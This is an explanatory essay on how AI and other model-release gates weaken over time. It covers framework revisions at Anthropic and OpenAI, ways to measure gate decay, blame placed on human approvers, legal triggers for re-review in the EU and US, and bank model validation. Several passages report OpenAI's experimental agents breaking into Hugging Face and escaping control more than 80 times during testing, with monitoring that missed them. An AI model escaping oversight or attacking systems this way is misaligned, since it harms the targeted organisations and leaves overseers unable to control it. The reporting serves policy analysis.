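Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The policy's July 2026 version separates the company's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

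Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could end up setting the pace. It says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is more sympathetic. It would rather Anthropic be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

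Some earlier revisions also followed a failure or came just before a rule took effect. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which may well be true. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand. It said the main danger came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, not from employees stealing the model.

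Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the overall pace of AI progress. If AI tools doubled the pace but a shortage of computing power halved it, progress would continue at its old rate and the second condition would not be met. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway acceleration, which this case might not be. But under this version, models could be doing a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

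The threshold still took effect after the revisions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Under the July policy, a risk report covering a model that crosses the threshold needs outside review if the public version omits important information.

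OpenAI also stopped rating models on persuasion in April 2025. Under its 2023 framework, a high persuasion rating would have blocked release, but a medium one did not. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had reached "medium" when OpenAI dropped the category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", since the old framework's worst case was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

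Under OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group advises on safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the new text clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

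In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again. It had just found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This time the company tightened its controls before rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on its largest planned run. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they must pause the activity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

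OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), that monitoring did not cover the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A pipeline that exempts "minor" changes can fail in the same way, because someone has to judge how risky a change is before running the check that would measure its risk.

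Not every revision weakens a gate. A threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026, and some of Anthropic's changes added outside scrutiny. A revision is more concerning when the people approving a looser rule have a model that would have failed the old one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose policy changes and also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve the changes after consulting a separate trust, and the company publishes a log of them. A developer could go further by applying a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change.

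### Measuring decay

The simplest measure is the *exception rate*, the share of releases that skip or relax a gate, but it can fall while the problem grows. If a team goes from 10 exceptions in 100 releases to 30 in 600, the rate halves but the number triples. The rate also falls if people relabel changes as minor or stop recording bypasses. The issuer can detect both practices by listing everything that changed in the live system and calculating the share that had a full review.

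A falling *refusal rate* may mean that reviewers have given up, or that engineers now fix faults before submitting candidates. Planted defects can help distinguish between these explanations. If the refusal rate drops from 8% to 2% but reviewers still catch as many planted defects as before, the candidates have probably improved. Setting a target for refusals would make the rate useless, because reviewers could meet the target by blocking good candidates.

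*Review time* should include only the time someone spends examining the evidence. Otherwise, a request that waits six days and gets a one-minute look would appear to have been reviewed thoroughly. The median could be 30 minutes even if a quarter of approvals took less than one. A better-organised test report can also make reviews faster without making them worse, while leaving the page open during lunch makes a review look longer than it was.

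*Overdue follow-ups* are emergency changes that were due for review after release but were not reviewed by their deadline. Suppose a team makes ten emergency changes a month and reviews eight. It can report an 80% review rate, but after a year it has 24 unreviewed changes in service, and those are probably the hardest to assess. Staff can hide the backlog by extending deadlines or closing reviews without doing them. The age of the oldest unreviewed change, counted from the day it went live, is harder to disguise.

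## Who is responsible when an approved model fails?

When an approved model harms someone, the approver is easy to blame, even if others had far more control over what went wrong. This is because the registry may show within seconds who approved the model, while it takes much longer to find out who shortened the tests, set the release date or decided that one person should review every candidate.

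### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the public blamed the person nearest an automated system, although that person had limited control over it. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

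One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no direct reading of the water level. A tank that stayed full misled them, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about problems with a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

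In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the automatic system handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already started replacing this type of sensor, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

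The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea about public perceptions, so they don't show how often people blame the wrong person. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 also made real mistakes. Still, under aviation certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so after a crash the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Similarly, a release pipeline that delivers a test report and waits for a signature has worked as designed, which leaves only the approver's judgement to blame.

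### The 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

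The automated system controlled the steering and speed. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so it left the response to Vasquez.

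Vasquez could have braked or steered at any time. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

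Uber controlled the conditions in which Vasquez worked. It disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving. In late 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the video, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

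The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The NTSB's chair called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, quoted in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local county had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further explanation, as Jones Day (2019) reports. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

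Vasquez only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone, because she had the means to stop the car and a clear duty to watch the road. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. She had completed that route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would stop watching, and had months to address the problem. Holding Vasquez responsible for her part was reasonable, but treating her as the only person or organisation that should face criminal charges is much harder to justify.

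### When is it fair to blame the approver?

An approver can fairly take responsibility for a failure if four conditions hold:

- **Knowledge:** the approver had evidence relevant to the fault.
- **Time:** there was enough time to examine that evidence.
- **Authority:** the approver could refuse without being punished or routinely overruled.
- **Influence:** a refusal would have changed what happened.

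Suppose one approver at the card issuer signs three releases a week and another signs 300 a day. Both work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, and 2% of the candidates they receive have a serious defect. The last row is based on both approvers finding 70% of these defects, which is generous because people who review mostly sound work often find far fewer.

| | Three a week | 300 a day |
|---|---|---|
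| Most time available per candidate | 13 hours | 96 seconds |
| Candidates a year | 150 | 75,000 |
| Defective candidates a year | 3 | 1,500 |
| Defective candidates signed a year | about 1 | 450 |

Even at this find rate, the busier approver signs off on about nine defective candidates a week, so a failure in a model this person approved is very weak evidence of carelessness. Refusing candidates also takes time. If the approver refused six a day and spent half an hour explaining each refusal, only one minute would remain for each of the 300 candidates.

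The approver who signs three a week has enough time, but may still fail the other conditions. If the test report contained no results for one country, the approver could be at fault for not noticing the gap, but not for missing an error that only those results would have revealed. If managers reverse most refusals, the approver has little authority. And if the system automatically approves any request left unanswered for a week, withholding a signature wouldn't have stopped the release.

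The busier approver still has some responsibility. An approver who knows that 96 seconds is too short but keeps signing as if each review were complete misleads everyone who relies on the signature. It would be fair to blame that person for not raising the problem, and fairer still to blame a manager who heard about it and kept the quota. An approver who wrote the rules that sort candidates automatically should also answer for those rules.

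### Who answers in law?

Legal responsibility usually falls first on the company, no matter who signed the approval. The main exception here is UK finance, where regulators can also hold a named executive responsible.

| Rule | Who answers | What the claimant or regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Usually the employer | Carelessness that caused harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | A defect that caused harm |
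| UK senior managers regime | A named executive, as well as the firm | The firm broke a rule in that executive's area, and the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |

Under negligence law, an employer is generally liable for its employees' careless work. An injured person can often sue the employee too, but the company is more likely to have money or insurance. A company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and a record of human approval can help. This gives companies a reason to collect signatures even if the reviews catch very few problems.

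The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software and AI systems. People can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data such as family photographs. They don't have to show that anyone was careless, so the approver's diligence doesn't affect the claim. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects it introduces through later updates.

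Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include test results and approval records. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer may escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not just because its own tests missed it. The directive would rarely help the card issuer's customers, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

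Since 2016, UK banks have had to give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready to run the system.

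A senior manager may know little about any one model, but usually has the authority to hire reviewers, limit the number of releases and change the rules. The UK approach therefore matches responsibility with control more closely than blaming whoever signed would. It could still push blame downwards if executives collect more signatures from junior staff to prove they took reasonable steps. Basic conduct rules apply to most other bank employees, so regulators could also act against a careless approver.

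### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the July attack in which the company's experimental models broke into Hugging Face. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and it rejects the idea that the AI simply went rogue.

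The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learnt of the attack from Hugging Face and has since admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", placeholders for people or organisations the state may identify later. The suit names no engineer, approver or executive. A release approver could not have prevented this attack, because the models were still in testing.

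*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

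In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A chief executive has authority and influence over releases, so the dispute is likely to be about what Altman knew and did.

### Does company liability protect the approver?

Scapegoating might seem a minor problem if the company pays for the harm, and some evidence supports this view. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and OpenAI blamed tests and procedures in their published accounts of the failures described earlier, and named no employee.

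Liability determines who compensates the victims, but a liable company can still dismiss an employee or describe the failure as one person's mistake. After hackers stole data on over 140 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in 2017, its former chief executive told Congress that an individual had failed to pass on a warning about a software flaw. The House Oversight Committee found in a 2018 report that Equifax had dismissed a senior official the day before that testimony for not forwarding an email, although nobody had told him to forward it. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million over the breach.

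Blaming an employee doesn't usually release the company from liability for the mistake, but it can persuade customers and regulators that the rest of the system is sound, which is the protection Elish describes. The Equifax and Uber cases show that individuals can suffer even when the company pays. They don't show how common this is, and companies rarely publish disciplinary records.

### Matching responsibility to control

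Companies can make the approver's job fairer by changing the working conditions. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. The card issuer could similarly limit how many candidate models each person reviews and protect reviewers who refuse to approve one.

It could also make each signature more specific. An approver might certify that they compared results for each customer group but did not inspect the training data. The registry could record who set the pass mark, the review quota and the release date, so that investigators examine those decisions as well as the approver's.

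Investigators can also try to learn from a failure without deciding whom to punish. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. This makes it easier for people to admit mistakes, but someone else then has to hold the responsible parties to account.

Outside auditors could examine factors that no individual approver controls, such as review workloads and how often managers overturn refusals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards for the audits.

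The agreement is also nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so it doesn't legally require a company to stop a release if an auditor objects. An auditor with too little access or time could become another moral crumple zone, because the company could point to a clean audit after a failure. The NTSB recommended a stricter arrangement for self-driving cars in Arizona. Developers would have to submit a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and a group of experts would evaluate it before the state granted a testing permit.

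## When does changing a model legally require a new review?

Companies mostly decide for themselves which changes go through their gates, but legislators have set rules for some products, including medical software and the largest general-purpose models. Under the laws described below, the duty to conduct a new review depends on how big the change is, whether the developer planned it in advance, or how much time has passed.

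None of these review requirements applies to the card issuer's fraud detector. The EU's AI Act classes software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts fraud detection, and bank supervisors have separate rules for model changes. Suppose instead that a large AI company retrains its general-purpose model every week. It sells the model as a chatbot and also sells hospitals a program that uses the model to flag suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays.

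### Four kinds of trigger

If any change triggers a review, a model updated weekly would need 52 reviews a year. Most would find nothing wrong, and people tend to miss more faults when they rarely find any.

A *threshold* exempts small changes, but someone has to choose what to measure, and a developer can make many changes that each stay just below the limit. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is fairly easy to count but a poor guide to behaviour. For example, the word limits in Claude Code's prompt lowered quality without any training.

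With a *pre-approved plan*, reviewers judge a family of changes at once, before the changed models exist. The plan can therefore be no better than the tests it commits the developer to running.

A review held at fixed intervals can reveal gradual changes that wouldn't be apparent from any single update. But if a company releases a version every week, a review every two years examines one version in 104.

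### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the requirements. An outside body takes part in the assessment of products such as medical devices, but providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

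The provider must do a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. As Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains, a change counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it also does one of two things:

- It affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
- It alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

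The Act also exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The results must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Planned weekly retraining should be exempt too, because the definition covers only unforeseen changes.

In its plan for the X-ray program, the company could describe weekly retraining on new scans and set a minimum accuracy for each age group. A version that fell below the minimum would be outside the plan, and so would one that also looked for lung cancer.

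Schnurr illustrates the harder cases with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The retailer then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The answer is much less clear if it does only one of the following:

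- It uses the software for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights through a menu that the vendor supplied.

Providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment, and a broad one avoids reassessments. When providers assess their own systems, no outsider checks in advance whether the assessment is too broad.

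In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and don't count, with numerical thresholds where feasible. Such lists would make the rule more predictable, which businesses want. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.)

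Under the EU's general guide to product rules, manufacturers who need a new assessment after changing a product don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. Those aspects are hard to identify in a retrained model because new weights can change any output.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require anyone to reassess a high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules now start on August 2, 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU's separate law on medical devices, which has its own rules for significant changes, still applies.

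The amendments also clarified a grace period for older systems. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before a cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full.

The grace period creates a second trigger. A provider loses the exemption if the design changes significantly, even if it planned the change, which is not the case for substantial modification. The recital that explains the rule does not settle whether new weights count as a design change. It also describes the condition in two ways, first as a design that "remains unchanged" and then as the absence of any "significant change". If a court took the stricter view, the X-ray program could lose its exemption at the first weekly retraining. A cautious provider could freeze its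 model, but this would keep an ageing model in use for legal reasons.

### One third of the original compute

The EU rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, set a different threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the adaptation significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission assumes such a change if the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

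Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify general-purpose models become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", and even then their duties cover only the modification. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of that, or 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning takes 10^21 operations, it reaches one ten-thousandth of the threshold. If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

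The compute test applies only to these downstream companies. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any later training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, even if it makes the model more specialised. The developer could therefore retrain its model every week without creating a new one in this sense. It would still have its existing duties, including keeping the technical documentation up to date.

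A company can also take on heavy legal duties without training a model. If it writes a prompt that turns a general chatbot into a recruiting tool for ranking CVs, the new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system once the rules for such systems apply.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the US

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) notes that AI software needing repeated adjustment could require a separate application each time. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days. At that pace, a company that applied every week would have about 13 versions of an X-ray program under review at once.

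A *predetermined change control plan* avoids this queue. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and one authorisation can cover both the device and the planned changes. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A notice from the FDA (2024) about an earlier edition lists what a plan should contain, which for the X-ray program might look like this:

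| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Weekly retraining on new scans from the same kinds of scanner, for the same purpose |
| Protocol for developing, testing and releasing them | Each version must catch at least 88% of pneumonia cases on held-out scans, with no age group more than two points below the authorised version |
| Impact assessment | One large hospital could dominate the new data, so the company caps each hospital's share |

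A version that fails the test isn't released. If the company wants the program to detect tuberculosis as well, the company has to submit a new application, because the plan covers only pneumonia.

Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a product with a change control plan. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020 and highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan in its 2021 action plan for AI medical software.

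Of the laws described here, this arrangement is closest to a promotion gate. The regulator approves the rule, and the manufacturer applies it to each candidate. The gate has the weaknesses of any automated test. If the company learns 52 pass-or-fail results a year from the same held-out scans, it needs about 25,000 scans of pneumonia patients to keep the error within three points at 0.9999 reliability, by the earlier formula for adaptive reuse. A plan that specified only 1,000 scans would give much weaker protection at the end of the year than at the start, though it would look rigorous.

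### New and modified frontier models in two US states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions.

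Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so a gradual loss of accuracy on X-rays would not qualify.

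SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the developer decides whether a modification is big enough to require a report. A developer could set a high threshold and report rarely, but outsiders can read the threshold and object. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

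SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report, but no official has to approve the model, and the developer can release it at the same time as the report. SB 53 is therefore a much weaker gate than the FDA's system, though a false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains almost the same trigger, and large developers again decide what counts as substantial. New York also requires them to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to identify the company, its owners and its contacts. Unless the state office asks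 for more, renewal will update these details without any review of the model. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened.

Both states also require large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. In California, large developers must also send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that retrains a model and uses it only in-house does not have to produce a transparency report, but it may have to include the model in these summaries.

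Illinois has also passed a frontier-model law. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, but as of September Congress had not enacted a comprehensive law.

### What the weekly model would need

Suppose the AI company trained its general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Each Monday it releases a retrained version to chatbot users and the hospitals.

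| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a weekly version would need |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (X-ray program) | Start in August 2028 | A new assessment if the change is a substantial modification |
| EU general-purpose rules (model) | In force | Up-to-date documentation, but no new-model status |
| FDA rules (X-ray program) | In force | The plan's own tests, or a new application if a significant change falls outside the plan |
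| SB 53 (model) | In force | A transparency report if the company's own test classes the version as substantially modified |
| RAISE Act (model) | Starts in January 2027 | The same kind of report |

With well-written plans, the company might release 52 versions a year without any outside review. One retraining could also have different results under different laws. If a new version became much better at planning cyberattacks but read X-rays as well as before, the company might have to report to California while its FDA plan required no further action. If the new version instead became worse at reading children's X-rays, the FDA plan might require further action while California required no report.

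The company also has to work out when in the pipeline a legal duty begins. A canary release puts the new version to real use, possibly before anyone has finished a new assessment. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which is regulated separately for high-risk systems. Schnurr notes that the status of common trials, such as A/B tests and previews for selected customers, remains uncertain. Under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders primarily for development or evaluation is not deployment. But canary users do their ordinary work with the model, so a developer cannot safely assume that this exception covers a canary release. It is safer to complete any required assessment or report before the canary starts.

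### How small changes add up

Suppose the X-ray program catches 90% of pneumonia cases when the FDA authorises it, and is then retrained every week. If each retraining moves that share up or down at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the changes mostly cancel out. Their total after a year has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √52, or about 2.2 points. But if something lowers the share every week, such as new training data with a growing proportion of mislabelled scans, the losses add up. At 0.2 points a week, the program loses 10.4 points in a year and catches fewer than 80% of cases.

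Comparing each version only with the one before it could miss this decline, as in the earlier fraud model example. A limit of two points below the authorised version would stop it in week 11.

Comparing a new version with the original also makes the loss easier to measure. If the company tested two versions on separate sets of 1,000 pneumonia scans, chance alone would typically shift the difference between their scores by about 1.3 points. Variation that large would hide a weekly loss of 0.2 points, but not a yearly loss of 10.4 points.

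The laws differ in what they compare a new version with.

| Test | Point of comparison | Do small changes add up? |
|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | The first conformity assessment | Yes, until a new assessment replaces it |
| EU one-third compute test | The original model's training compute | Not across different companies |
| FDA, no plan | The version the FDA last cleared | Yes |
| FDA, with a plan | Whatever the plan specifies | Only if the plan measures total change |
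| SB 53 and RAISE, "substantially modified" | The developer's choice | Only if the developer counts them |
| SB 53 and RAISE, 10^26 operations | All training so far | Yes |

The FDA has addressed the problem most directly. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, it tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the most recently cleared version, so a series of minor changes can eventually require a new application. US law also limits drift from one product to the next. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one, but if the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes.

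The EU's compute test is easy to stay below. If three companies adapt a model in turn, each using 30% of the original model's training compute, they add 90% in total, but none passes the one-third threshold. Freshfields describes the test as applying to a single "modification", which leaves open how to count a series of small modifications by the same company. If each weekly update counted separately, a company could replace most of a model's behaviour over several years without becoming its provider.

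California and New York decide which models count as frontier models by the total compute used to train them. California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) both add the compute from later fine-tuning to that of the original training. A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train is below the limit of 10^26. If each weekly update uses another 2 × 10^23, the 26th takes the total past the limit, and the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases that version.

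After that, no fixed measure applies. A developer that compares each version with the previous week's might never find one substantially modified, even if the model has changed completely since the developer's last report. Comparing each version with the last one reported on would avoid this. Because large developers have to publish their method, regulators and researchers can at least find out which comparison they use.

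A change to one system can also affect how another behaves. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, uses those ratings to set its alarms for deterioration afterwards. If the first vendor retrains its model within its approved plan, some older patients may move from high risk to low. The new ratings may be more accurate, but the second program will then apply looser alarm limits to those patients, and nobody has tested whether that is safe. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, since the first followed its plan and the second changed nothing. To find the problem, someone would have to test the two programs together after each update.

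## How do banks review more models than their validators can handle?

Large banks rank their models by how much harm a mistake could do. They review the most important ones often and others every few years, and only monitor the rest. They have had a long time to develop this system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

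Supervisors took an early interest in banks' models because they help decide who gets a loan and, at many large banks, how much capital the bank must hold against losses. A bad model can therefore endanger depositors as well as shareholders. Supervisors can also send examiners to read a bank's records, so banks have had to justify their model approvals to outsiders for longer than most other companies that use models.

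### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on models that underestimated how far different investments could lose value together. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that a lack of independent challenge to those models contributed to the losses.

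SR 11-7 expected banks to keep an *inventory* of their models, with details such as each model's purpose and limits. It also expected each model to undergo *validation*, in which people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval assessed whether it was sound and fit for its use. At least once a year, banks were to check that each model still worked and that its validation was still sufficient.

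Suppose a bank's validator receives the fraud detector from the earlier examples. The validator first examines the design, such as whether the training data include facts the bank would not know at the time of a payment. The validator then does *outcomes analysis*, comparing the model's scores with the frauds customers later reported. The validator also checks the plan for monitoring the model after release, including who has to act if its catch rate falls.

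The guidance called good criticism of a model *effective challenge*. The critics need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. Neither a junior analyst who can't delay a release nor a senior manager who can't follow the mathematics meets this standard.

A formal review can still fail to stop a faulty model. In January 2012 JPMorgan's investment office won approval for a new model of how much its trades might lose. The model roughly halved the reported risk of a portfolio that had been exceeding its limit. JPMorgan's 2013 report found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the trades look less risky. The reviewers knew that staff ran the spreadsheets by hand and that this could cause errors, but they approved the model under pressure to finish quickly. The trades lost about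 $6 billion that year, although the faulty model was only one of the causes.

One failure doesn't show how often validation works. Banks publish very little about the faults their validators find, so there is no good public estimate of how many bad models validation stopped during fifteen years of SR 11-7.

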